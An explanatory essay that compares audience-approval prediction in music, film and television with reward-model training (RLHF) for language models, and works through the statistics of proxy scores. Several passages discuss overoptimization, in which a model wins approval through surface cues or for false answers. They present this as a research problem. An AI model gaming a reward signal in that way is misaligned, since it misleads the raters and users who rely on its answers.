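# Optimizing media for predicted audience approval, and what the record suggests about training language models against human raters

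## Predicted approval and how it shapes what gets made

Predicted approval is an estimate of how an audience will judge a work. Record labels, film studios and television networks have collected such estimates for decades, through test screenings, pilot tests and, more recently, software that scores songs, and used them to help decide what to release and what to change. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now work in a similar way. They train a second model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust the language model until it produces answers that the second model scores highly.

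A predictor is anything that forecasts audience approval, such as a hit-song classifier, a test audience watching a rough cut, or a neural network. Its score is a proxy, the quantity that people measure and try to raise. The target is what they want the score to stand for, such as enjoyment, lasting popularity, or a correct answer. A predictor can be useful even if its score matches the target only loosely. How much the mismatch matters depends on how hard a producer pushes output toward a high score (the optimization pressure), which varies greatly with how the producer uses the score.

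### Selection, revision and training

A record label with eight finished songs and money to promote one can pick the song with the highest predicted score. This doesn't change the songs, and their writers may never hear about the score. The number of songs limits how strongly the label can optimize for the score, because it can do no better than the best-scoring song it already has.

A studio that reshoots a film's ending after a test screening is using the audience's score to change the film itself. Revision can add a feature the original lacked, and the people making the change know what they are trying to achieve. It usually stops after a few rounds because reshoots cost money.

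Training on predicted approval scores changes the language model itself, so each score affects everything the model makes afterwards. Human artists also learn from approval, but they do so over years, while teachers, rivals and their own taste influence them in other directions. A language model can go through thousands of updates in one training run, all guided by the predicted score.

### How a language model learns from raters

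A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but does not make it follow instructions. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because a web page that opens with a question may continue that way. Also, nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most requests. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lays out in three steps. Its chapter *Preference Data* explains the intuition behind RLHF, that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

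*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers used the procedure to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as raters, who first wrote good answers themselves. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Then came the comparisons. The researchers drew on a further set of about 33,000 prompts. For each one a rater saw between four and nine answers and ranked them. Nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs, and each pair records that one answer beat another. From these records the researchers trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the numbers to the choices:

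P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. With a one-point gap, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the other. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty.

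The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the answers the contractors wrote had an average score of zero. The data are also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong.

In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Without any restraint the language model could drift toward strange text that happens to score well, far from anything the raters ever judged. The training objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the starting point:

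maximize the average of r − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the natural logarithm of each answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. For an answer that has become twenty times as likely, that logarithm is about 3. With the weight β at 0.1, such an answer must score 0.3 points higher to offset the penalty.

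This objective has an exact solution. The ideal trained model would give each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), so β determines how much a small lead in score raises an answer's probability. If the starting model produces two answers equally often, then at β = 1 the ideal trained model would produce them in the same proportions as raters choose them. At lower values of β, it would produce the favorite more often than raters choose it, and a 60/40 split among raters can become nearly 100/0 in the output. Real training runs only approximate this solution, but it shows why changing β adjusts the optimization pressure.

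Ouyang and colleagues also used their reward model's scores outside the training loop, to choose among versions of the model that imitated the contractors. In a small contest, two of the paper's authors each spent an hour looking for the opening text that would best get plain GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the team used the reward model to pick the winner.

### How good the predictor was, and what it did

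Two InstructGPT raters agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. The reward model matched the choices of the raters it had learned from 72% of the time, and those of raters whose judgments it had never seen 70% of the time. It therefore predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have. If the raters are interchangeable, 73% agreement implies that no predictor could get more than about 84% of individual choices right. The reward model's errors came partly from disagreement among raters and partly from the model itself.

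Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the raters had to guess what those customers had wanted. Raters were told to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about those. Ouyang and colleagues therefore say that the procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves, and make no larger claim about human values. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". A single number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as any bias the rating interface introduced.

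The training worked despite these gaps. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should stick to the supplied text, the rate of invented material fell from 41% to 21%. Performance dropped on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but the researchers recovered much of that loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. Anyone who argues that predicted approval does harm has to account for these results, in which fairly strong pressure toward an imperfect score made the product better by several measures.

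A smaller experiment with music was less successful. The essay *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes preference training as teaching a network to imitate critics instead of experts, and reports an attempt to apply it to tunes written in a text notation. Between November 2019 and January 2020, the author collected about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds of sampling and retraining. In blind comparisons, the tuned model's pieces won only 93 of 210. The author mainly suspects there were too few ratings, though the reward model also seemed easy to exploit.

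One fault came from the software, which OpenAI had written for English prose. It gave a fixed score of −1 to any sample without a period in roughly the right place, which was a crude but reasonable check for a finished sentence in English. The tune notation rarely uses periods, so every tune got −1.

### Human ratings in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use other sources of reward alongside human raters. In AI feedback, a language model compares or grades answers in place of a person, sometimes against a written rubric. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer or runs the code against tests. Lambert says developers use preferences when no right answer exists, for instance to decide which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer.

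Leading laboratories still use human judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists human-preference data among the material for post-training, the phase after a model's initial learning from text. Laboratories still treat such data as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert. A small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and typically delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. Arena, a company that runs a public site where visitors vote between pairs of model answers, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, some eight months after it began selling comparison tests to businesses.

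Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The comparison with the media industries applies to the part of training that depends on human ratings, or on AI judges that have learned to imitate them. It does not apply when a program checks whether an answer is correct, as with a sum, because that check does not involve predicting anyone's approval. Outsiders cannot say how much of the training depends on ratings by humans or these AI judges.

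### Goodhart's law and the best of eight

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the premises that RLHF inherited from older fields, including the premise that a higher score corresponds to better behavior. The standard reason to doubt this premise is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control.

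Lambert quotes both, and distinguishes the resulting problem, overoptimization, from the more familiar overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. In overoptimization, the score can keep rising even on new examples while the outcome it is meant to track stalls or falls. Researchers have measured this pattern in reward models.

Much of this follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a label's predictor correlates at 0.3 with the true quality of songs, by whatever standard the label cares about, and that predicted scores and true quality both follow a bell curve. If the label picks the best-scoring of eight random songs, the winner's predicted score will be 1.42 standard deviations above average, on average. Its expected true quality will be only 0.3 × 1.42, or about 0.43, standard deviations above average.

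The label has still gained something, because the winner is better than the average song about two times in three. A perfect predictor would have gained it 1.42. More candidates raise both numbers, but they also widen the gap between them:

| Songs to choose from | Winner's average predicted score | Winner's average true quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
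| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |

True quality never falls in this table. Selecting more strictly from a fixed pool leads only to disappointing results, as long as the correlation holds even at the highest scores. Quality can decline if the link between score and quality holds for ordinary works but fails at the extremes, which a model can reach through intense training. It can also decline if the producer finds an easy way to raise the score that doesn't improve quality, or that lowers it.

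The example also suggests looking for such a shortcut among the factors that affect the score but are unrelated to quality. The best-scoring song of eight is on average 0.43 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 1.36 above it in these other factors combined. If they are only luck, they differ from one winner to the next and produce no pattern. But if they include a steady trait, such as loudness in a recording, the label will select for loudness much more effectively than for quality.

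The winning songs will also resemble one another, because selection narrows the range of whatever the predictor responds to, which here is mostly something other than quality. If the label repeats the exercise many times, the predicted scores of its chosen songs have a standard deviation of 0.61, compared with 1 for all songs. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.97, almost the same as before selection.

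### Three charges and the evidence they need

Critics of audience research and critics of RLHF make much the same complaints. They say that optimizing for predicted approval makes output more alike, rewards surface cues, and lowers quality. Each of these claims requires a different kind of evidence.

Homogenization is a measured fall in the variety of what producers make. To attribute it to predictors, a researcher needs a measure of variety, such as the spread of melodies among hit songs or of program types in a schedule, and a comparison in which the use of predictors is the main difference. Such comparisons are rare in historical data, where songs may grow more alike because a few companies buy up the rest or because everyone adopts the same equipment. The comparison is cleaner with language models, since a researcher can give one model the same request before and after preference training.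 Variety can fall without a loss of quality, since ten nearly identical answers to a medical question may all be right.

A surface cue is a feature that raises a score without improving what the score should measure. A correlation between a feature and the score is weak evidence that the feature is a surface cue. Longer answers, for example, may win more comparisons because they are more complete, in which case length is a fair sign of quality. A better test is to change only the feature, for instance by padding an answer with sentences that add no information, and check whether the score rises. Showing that the score also shaped what producers made requires evidence that they used the feature more once the score began to matter to them.

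Lower quality is the most serious charge and the hardest to prove, because proving it requires a measure of quality that does not come from the predictor. There are three such measures. The first is whether the people who bought the record, watched the series or acted on the answer are still glad of it later. The second is the judgment of experts such as critics, musicians, doctors or programmers, who notice faults the public misses but have professional tastes it may not share. The third is factual correctness, which applies to a translation or a medical answer but hardly at all to a pop song.

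The same work can be good by one of these standards and bad by another. A user who never checks a confident wrong answer may still be satisfied with it later, while a specialist would reject it at once. A finding that some practice lowered quality therefore means little unless the researchers specify the standard. For songs and television programs, they mostly have to choose between the judgments of audiences and experts. But many tasks people give language models have known correct answers, so researchers can detect when a model wins approval for false ones.

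## How well hit songs can be predicted

A hit-song predictor scores how likely a song is to succeed, based on its recording and sometimes its lyrics. Software first turns each song into a list of numbers that describe its sound or words. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, then trains on older songs that people have labeled as hits or non-hits. It can then score unreleased songs. Companies have sold such scores since the early 2000s, but they published little that would let anyone check them.

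### Hit Song Science

The best-known commercial predictor was Hit Song Science, which the Barcelona company Polyphonic HMI adapted from banking and telecoms technology. According to The Register's *Spaniards develop chart-topping program* (2005), the program measured 20 elements of a song, such as melody, tempo and chord progression, and compared them with 30 years of Billboard hit singles. A Guardian article reprinted by KDnuggets (2005) describes a group of musicians opening their result, which shows a cluster of dots with a red spot among them for their own song and a score of seven. One of them is sure that the record company will now agree to a meeting.

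Polyphonic said it had predicted strong sales for Norah Jones and Maroon 5, and Stereophile's *Music by the Numbers* repeats a figure of 95% accuracy. Neither claim means much without a count of the songs that scored well and then flopped. A review chapter, *Hit Song Science* (2011), criticizes hit-prediction companies for not disclosing how their predictions worked or any data for checking them.

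Similarity to past hits is also a doubtful predictor of success. Michael Mauskapf and Noah Askin analyzed 60 years of the Billboard Hot 100. According to Columbia Business School's summary of their paper, the songs that climb highest tend to be less similar to their predecessors, though not too different. A program that rewards similarity would give lower scores to some of those songs.

### The first public tests

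Dhanaraj and Logan (2005) published the method behind their hit predictor in *Automatic Prediction of Hit Songs*. They cut each recording into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds and described the tone color of each slice with about 20 numbers. A clustering program had already sorted slices from about 200 songs into common types, 32 of them in one of the best versions. They then counted how often each type occurred in a song, which reduced the song to 32 numbers. These counts discard the order of the slices, so the classifier could not use the melody or the timing of the chorus. For the lyrics, another program learned eight topics from word patterns and measured how much of each topic a song contained.

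The researchers defined a hit as any song that had reached No. 1 in the United States, Britain or Australia since 1956. They had both audio and lyrics for only 91 of the 4,439 hits, and combined these with other songs to make a set of about 1,700. They judged the classifier by its ROC area, the chance that a random hit gets a higher score than a random non-hit, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The best results were 0.66 from audio, 0.68 from lyrics and 0.69 from both, which are too close to rank with so few hits.

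The most useful clue in the lyrics was that songs without the vocabulary of heavy metal or new-age music were more likely to be hits. A classifier can learn this from genre alone, without finding anything that separates a good pop song from a bad one.

*Hit Song Science Is Not Yet a Science* (Pachet and Roy, 2008) reported a larger test on 32,978 songs. Trained listeners had spent about six minutes on each song, filling in 632 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as style, mood and instruments. Three of the labels recorded low, medium or high popularity. Pachet and Roy tried to predict those three from standard audio features, from audio features that Sony had developed for popular music, and from the other 629 labels. As a check, they also trained a classifier only on how many times each letter appeared in the song's title.

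Their measure runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are right. They computed it for both the "yes" and the "no" answers and kept the lower value:

| Input | Low popularity | Medium popularity | High popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27 | 22 | 3 |
| Letters in the title | 32 | 28 | 3 |
| Standard audio features | 36 | 36 | 4 |
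| Sony's audio features | 35 | 34 | 3 |
| Listeners' labels | 41 | 37 | 3 |

The same methods worked well for some other subjective qualities. For "nostalgic mood", Sony's features scored 48, against 6 for guessing. Pachet and Roy concluded that the software had practically failed to learn popularity. The last column supports this for big hits, but they slightly overstate the case for the other two categories, where every real input beat both guessing and the title letters.

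In 2011 a team at the University of Bristol replied with a "hit potential equation", which gave musical features different weights in different eras. According to *Dance Hit Song Prediction* (2019), the team claimed that hit song science was "once again a science". The equation could tell British top-five singles from songs that never rose above number 30 about 60% of the time, a modest result for a test that left out the songs in between.

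### Half a million British releases

These studies mostly used small or unusual collections. *Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs* (Interiano, Kazemi and colleagues, 2018) used more than 500,000 songs released in Britain between 1985 and 2015, and counted a song as a success if it entered the top 100. A public database supplied 18 computer-generated descriptions of each song, covering its mood, danceability, genre and whether the singer was male or female. The researchers trained random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees.

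A random forest trained on songs from 2013 correctly classified about 74% of songs from 2014. Training on songs from 2009 to 2013 gave 75% accuracy, but going back to 1985 gave only 70%. The researchers infer that musical fashions are short-lived. If so, much of Polyphonic's 30-year database probably did little to help predict new hits.

Accuracy rose to about 86% when the researchers added whether the artist had reached the top 100 in the previous five years. Such artists made between 51% and 68% of charting songs, depending on the year, and at most 2% of the others. Predictions based only on this chart history would therefore have been right roughly 80% of the time, more often than the random forest's predictions from all 18 musical descriptions. The 2% looks low for a comparison group that included album tracks, so chart history may improve predictions less in other data.

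All these percentages come from tests with equal numbers of charting and non-charting songs. A record label faces very different odds. The dataset has an average of 582 charting songs a year and 16,245 others, so about 3.5% of songs chart. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 new songs will chart, and that a predictor is right about 74% of both kinds. It will flag 30 of the 40 future hits, but it will also flag 250 of the 960 other songs. The share of flagged songs that chart is

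0.04 × 0.74 / (0.04 × 0.74 + 0.96 × 0.26) = 0.11

or about one in nine. At the dataset's own rate of 3.5% it falls to one in eleven. With 86% accuracy on both kinds, and 4% of songs charting, it would be one in five. A label would still do better with the predictor than by picking at random, when only one song in 25 would chart.

Accuracy alone can mislead even when a classifier is tested on a realistic mix of songs. *Beyond the Hook* (Mountzouris, 2025) reviews an earlier study of 7,556 songs, 254 of them hits, in which a classifier using audio was 96.5% accurate. The classifier found only 16% of the hits, and 31% of the songs it picked were hits. Predicting that no song would be a hit would have been 96.6% accurate.

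### The 97% claim

*Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak, June 2023) reported 97% accuracy using listeners' bodily responses. Axios' *Neuro-forecasting the next No. 1 song* (2023) repeated the figure and retold the Polyphonic story as an early success, while Scientific American found that other researchers in the field did not yet consider the problem solved.

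Thirty-three people wore heart-rate sensors while they listened to 24 recent songs. A streaming service chose the songs and classed 13 as hits and 11 as flops. Software from Immersion Neuroscience, a company also listed among the paper's affiliations, converted the heart data into a measure of "immersion", meant to capture attention and emotion. The listeners' own ratings did not distinguish hits from flops. Among songs they did not already know, they gave the hits an average of 4.49 out of 10 and the flops 4.48. A simple statistical model using two of the heart-based measures did better, correctly classifying 69% of the hits and 62% of the flops.

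Machine learning needs far more than 24 examples, so the researchers generated 10,000 artificial ones with the same statistical patterns. They trained their model on half of these and tested it on the other half. But all 10,000 came from the same 24 songs, so the test half was full of near copies of the training examples. Almost all of the model's predictions came from a method that classifies each new case by finding the most similar cases in its training data, so it could do well on the test by matching near copies.

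Researchers at Princeton University identified this as data leakage, an overlap between the data used to train a model and the data used to test it. When they corrected the error and tested the models on the original data, accuracy was little better than random. They could also reach 100% accuracy on the artificial data. Merritt and colleagues had admitted that they had no outside songs to test the model on and that it might have overfitted. The mistake is common outside music too. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collects reports of errors affecting 329 papers across 17 fields, and leakage was a problem in every field.

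### Predictions that start after release

Some recent studies do achieve high accuracy, but they use information that nobody has before a song comes out. Mountzouris correctly classified about 90% of a balanced set of 7,180 songs. The strongest predictor was Spotify's popularity score, which reflects how much people stream a track. The songs went back to 1985, so many of the scores came years after the chart runs they were supposed to predict. Charting and non-charting songs overlapped heavily on most of the musical measures. *Prediction of Spotify Chart Success Using Audio and Streaming Features* (Cabansag and Ntegeka, 2025) reached about 97%, but its songs came from Spotify's daily Top 200, and its inputs included stream counts and earlier chart positions. A label could use such a tool to decide where to spend its marketing budget, but not to choose which demo to record.

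Reisz, Servedio and Thurner (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of homophily and influencer networks on song popularity prediction*, tested predictions on data in which hits were as rare as they are in reality. They used data from last.fm, a site where people log what they play and can see what their friends play, and defined a hit as a song in roughly the top 1%. Their program made its prediction after a song had been played 200 times. When it used the artist's past popularity, the genre and the speed of those first plays, 14% of the songs it predicted would be hits became hits. Adding information about which listeners tended to influence their friends raised this to 21%, which is about twenty times better than chance but still means that about four out of five predicted hits failed.

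Researchers can largely remove the effect of fame by studying AI-generated music, which usually has no famous artist or record label behind it. In *APEX*, Husain and Herremans (2026) trained a predictor on only the audio of about 211,000 songs from Suno and Udio, two services that generate music. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.35 with the number of streams, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in streams, and about 0.4 with the number of likes. These correlations are not far above the 0.3 in the earlier example of a label choosing among eight songs.

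A recording's sound may be a better predictor of whether people will like it than of how many will try it. *Predicting Audio Popularity* (2026), a study of music and sound effects, found that descriptive data such as category and duration best predicted how often people downloaded a file, while acoustic features better predicted its average rating.

### One set of songs, eight histories

Better data and models might improve these results, but an online experiment called Music Lab suggests that the improvement would soon reach a limit. Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, *Science*, 2006). Participants chose which songs to hear, rated each one from one to five stars, and could then download it.

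Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers called this the independent condition and used a song's share of downloads there as a measure of its quality. Other visitors also saw how many times previous visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly split this group into eight "worlds". Each world started with zero downloads and its visitors saw only that world's counts, so the experiment tested the same songs eight times on similar audiences.

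The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. The second time, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight social worlds.

Visible download counts made the popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs those would be. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) gives the figures. With 48 songs, the average share of downloads is 2.1%. In the first experiment, a song's share differed by an average of 0.8 percentage points between two social worlds, compared with 0.5 points between two random halves of the independent group. In the second experiment, these differences were about 1.3 and 0.4 points. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

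This puts a ceiling on every predictor that works from the song alone. Call a song's share of downloads in world j m_j, its average across the worlds m̄, and the forecast s. The recording is the same in all eight worlds, so s must be the same too. The average squared error of the forecast is then

(s − m̄)² + the variance of m_j across the worlds

An ideal predictor can bring the first term to zero by forecasting the average. The second term remains, no matter how much information about harmony, lyrics or audience tastes the predictor uses. Only information that differs between the worlds, such as early download counts, can reduce it, which is why forecasts improve so much after release. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets than on their site, which would lower the ceiling on accuracy.

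This particular limit on prediction doesn't apply to reward models when raters judge answers separately, without seeing a running count of other people's votes. The disagreement among the InstructGPT raters is closer to the variation within the independent condition.

Krumme and colleagues later found a steadier signal in the same data by separating the choice to play a song from the choice to download it. Download counts changed which songs people tried, but once people had heard a song, social influence did not affect their chance of downloading it. A song's position on the screen also mattered, and in the second experiment songs that took an early lead by luck were moved to a better position. But position cannot explain all of the differences between the social worlds, because they also diverged in the first experiment, where the order was random.

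Their model also suggests that quality slowly comes to matter more. In a simulation of the second experiment with 100,000 listens instead of 2,500, people found more of the songs they wanted to keep, and downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 listens. Yet the unpredictability between social worlds fell by only about a third, whereas without social influence it almost vanished. Salganik told MIT News that the long-run predictions were interesting and that he hoped further experiments would test them. If the model is right, a label should judge a song's quality by the share of listeners who choose to keep it, which may not match its chart position.

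### What a weak predictor could do to music

Labels seem to have used hit scores mainly to select songs. Atmasphere's *Hit Song Science* (2003), a hostile blog post, says that Polyphonic marketed its software to record companies for deciding whether to release a song, and mentions Sony Music, RCA and Universal UK. The post relies on a company executive's statements, so it is poor evidence of how much the labels depended on the software. The musicians who scored a seven had also finished their song before they submitted it, and hoped only that the score would lead to an opportunity.

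Selecting songs this way can help a label. With a predictor as good as the one Interiano and colleagues built, a label that promoted only the flagged songs would raise its success rate from one in 25 to about one in nine, but it would miss a quarter of the future hits. Its releases would also shift toward the traits that the predictor scored highly. In the British data, charting songs were happier, brighter and more danceable than the rest.

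Music as a whole shows little sign of having followed those preferences. Between 1985 and 2015 songs became more danceable, but also less happy and less bright, even though happier and brighter songs were more likely to chart. This makes hit-prediction software an unlikely cause of any broad change in how varied popular music is. It doesn't rule out an effect at a few labels, since most of the 500,000 songs were probably never run through a predictor.

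Evidence that a label rewrote or re-recorded a song to raise its score is harder to find. A convincing case would include the song's scores before and after the change, and some proof that the label made the change because of the score. The prediction studies tested whether scores matched success, not how labels used them, and the companies that sold the scores kept their data private. The claim that such software changed how songs sound therefore remains unproven.

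Husain and Herremans suggest that developers of music generators could use their popularity score for preference tuning or reinforcement learning, and they put it in a form that allows this. Training would then optimize generators far more heavily for the score, even though it leaves nearly nine-tenths of the variation in streams unexplained.

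## Test screenings and television pilot tests

Hit-song software predicts approval from a recording alone, but film studios and television networks ask people. They show a rough cut of a film, or a pilot (a sample episode of a proposed series), to a few hundred recruited viewers and collect scores and comments. Viewers can explain a low score in their comments, so producers often use the results to change the work as well as to decide whether to release it.

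### How a film test works

In *Taste Test*, Maytum (2022) interviewed Kevin Goetz, a researcher who has tested more than 7,000 films. A studio first specifies the audience it wants, such as 60% women and 40% men. Recruiters then look for people who have enjoyed, for example, at least three films from a list of twelve, because someone who only likes action films is a poor judge of a period romance. They typically need about 1,400 people to accept to get 300 into the theater. The score therefore reflects the opinions of likely ticket buyers who showed up, not those of the general public.

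After the film, viewers fill in a questionnaire about their favorite scenes, the ending and anything that confused them. The main score is usually the percentage of viewers who say they would definitely or probably recommend the film to a friend. About 20 people stay for a group discussion. Goetz's team sends the studio and the filmmakers a 40-page report within 24 hours, according to a profile by the Rutgers Foundation. The filmmakers can then re-edit the film and test it again. Studios often do this five or more times, according to Macmillan's *Defining the Audience*, part of a filmmaking textbook.

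Changes made after test screenings vary in size. The makers of *Moonstruck* (1987) replaced the opening opera music with Dean Martin's "That's Amore" so that audiences would know they were watching a comedy. The makers of *Fatal Attraction* (1987) reshot the whole ending. In the first version, a woman who has had an affair with a married man kills herself, and test audiences felt let down. In the new version, his wife shoots her, and Goetz says the score rose by 25 points.

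Since the pandemic, Goetz's company has also run early tests online. It now asks viewers questions that help a studio decide whether to release a film in theaters or on a streaming service, according to Next TV's *Theatrical or Straight to Streaming*.

### Theater tests and cable tests

In *Getting It On* (1983), Brooks described how NBC tested pilots while he worked in its research department. For *The A-Team*, about 400 people sat in a Los Angeles theater and turned a knob right when they liked what they saw and left when they didn't. NBC normally preferred a cable test, in which subscribers to selected cable systems watched the pilot at home on an unused channel and researchers then asked for their opinions. By 2005 NBC wanted about 400 viewers for each of some 20 pilots and expected to interview roughly 30,000 people to find them, according to TelevisionWeek's *It's Time to Put Pilots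 to the Test* (2005).

A cable test comes closer to ordinary viewing, but researchers get no moment-by-moment record, and viewers may see other programs before the phone call. One researcher pointed out in Broadcasting & Cable's *TVs test pilots* that researchers also know little about the conditions in which people watched. A CBS executive said a cable test costs three to four times as much as a test in Las Vegas, where CBS recruits tourists at the MGM Grand hotel. CBS aims for 225 viewers at each stage of a pilot's testing, according to Next TV's *Inside TV's Secret Lab*, an account of a 2015 visit.

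In theaters run by the research company ASI, viewers turn a five-position dial that ranges from "like" to "dislike" and press a red button when they would change the channel. A Christian Science Monitor reporter joined a demonstration for the article *Before TV shows air, they have to survive ... The Lab*. The audience watched an unaired pilot about an undercover women's volleyball team. More than two-thirds of the women pressed the button within two minutes, while most of the men watched to the end.

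After watching a pilot, viewers are usually asked to rate it from excellent to poor, say how much effort they would make to see another episode, and judge each character, according to a former scheduling executive at NBC and Fox who writes the blog Revenge of the Masked Scheduler. Researchers then compare the answers with norms, the average scores of earlier pilots. They need separate norms for different kinds of show and character because dramas tend to test better than comedies and viewers often give villains lower scores, as executives explain in *WB Returning to Testing Pad* (Lisotta, 2005).

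Researchers present the results to the executives who choose the schedule and to those who developed the shows. These meetings can be tense. Some Fox executives were sure that *Them*, a pilot about aliens, would be a hit. When it got the lowest score of any drama that season, colleagues accused the researchers of fixing the results. Fox left the pilot off the schedule.

Networks can also keep a show and change it. CBS's research chief recalled in Broadcasting & Cable's *David Poltrack's Triumphs and Frustrations in TV Research* that the *CSI* pilot's score rose by 20% after the network cut scenes in which the hero's boss seemed to undermine him. The producers of *Falcon Crest* abandoned their first pilot and made another, which tested better, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

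### How well the scores predict success

In *Uses and Misuses of Program Research*, Brooks (1991) wrote that around 25% of new television programs succeed in most seasons. He also reported a study at one network in which pilots that tested strongly were more than twice as likely to succeed as those that tested moderately, which in turn succeeded more often than those that tested weakly. Among the insiders' accounts, this is the closest to a measured result. But Brooks doesn't give the number of pilots, define success or report a correlation between scores and ratings, and he made his living from this kind of research. Networks seem to have kept the underlying scores private.

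An NBC executive told Lisotta, in apparent contrast, that hits are found in the middle and upper-middle of the range, while very high scores may go to shows that viewers find comforting or feel they ought to watch. Both claims can be true because strong tests are rare. Suppose networks air 100 new series, of which 10 tested strongly, 50 moderately and 40 weakly. If 60% of the strong group, 28% of the moderate group and 12.5% of the weak group succeed, there are 25 hits. In this example, a strong pilot is more than twice as likely to succeed as a moderate one, but the strong group supplies only 6 of the hits, while the moderate group supplies 14.

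Several insiders think the tests are better at spotting failures than hits. The former scheduler says that pilots often test well and then fail, but rarely test badly and then succeed. Alan Wurtzel, then NBC's head of research, told Next TV that below a certain score a show "just won't" work. This is hard to check, because nobody can find out that a pilot was wrongly rejected unless somebody airs it anyway. Networks do air many pilots that test badly, because they have slots to fill. But if they give those shows worse time slots or less promotion, the low scores contribute to the shows' failure.

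A popular pilot can lead to a failed series for several reasons. A pilot often costs far more than a normal episode, so test viewers see things that are too expensive for later episodes. A comedy pilot about how the characters meet can leave viewers happy without showing them what a typical episode is like. Science fiction pilots tend to score well for their ideas but only moderately for their characters, who have to hold an audience for years. Brooks mentions an industry belief that pilots with cute dogs and children always do well. If so, dogs and children are surface cues, and he says good analysts check whether they alone have raised a score.

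People also overestimate what they will do. *What They Say and What They Do* (2023), a report for the Wallace Foundation, compared ticket buyers' intentions with their later behavior at three arts organizations. Of those who said they would "definitely" return within two years, 49% did, compared with 31% of those who said "probably". Watching another episode takes less effort than a night out, so the percentages may not carry over to television, but they show why researchers compare answers with norms instead of taking them at face value.

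### Reputation and originality

In *All Hits Are Flukes* (1994), Bielby and Bielby studied how network executives justify choices whose results they can't foresee. The four main American networks commissioned 112 pilots for the 1991–92 season and scheduled 38 of them. In March, when most of the pilots were still only scripts, the networks gave advertisers a short description of each. Bielby and Bielby recorded whether each description mentioned a successful producer, a star, an earlier hit or a source such as a film or novel, and whether it presented the show as mixing genres or breaking with them.

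A link to a successful producer was the only claim associated with a better chance of selection, 55% rather than 33%. Shows that networks presented as unconventional were less likely to be scheduled, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. None of the claims predicted a show's ratings or whether it would return for a second season. Bielby and Bielby conclude that executives cite a producer's reputation to make a gamble look reasonable to advertisers and local stations.

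Bielby and Bielby's evidence that reputation doesn't predict success is fairly weak. With at most 38 shows to compare, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The selection process could also have hidden such an effect. If an unknown producer needed a better pilot than a famous one to get on the air, the shows that aired might do equally well even if fame was a good sign among all 112 pilots. Bielby and Bielby also had no test scores, so their results provide little evidence about the accuracy of pilot tests.

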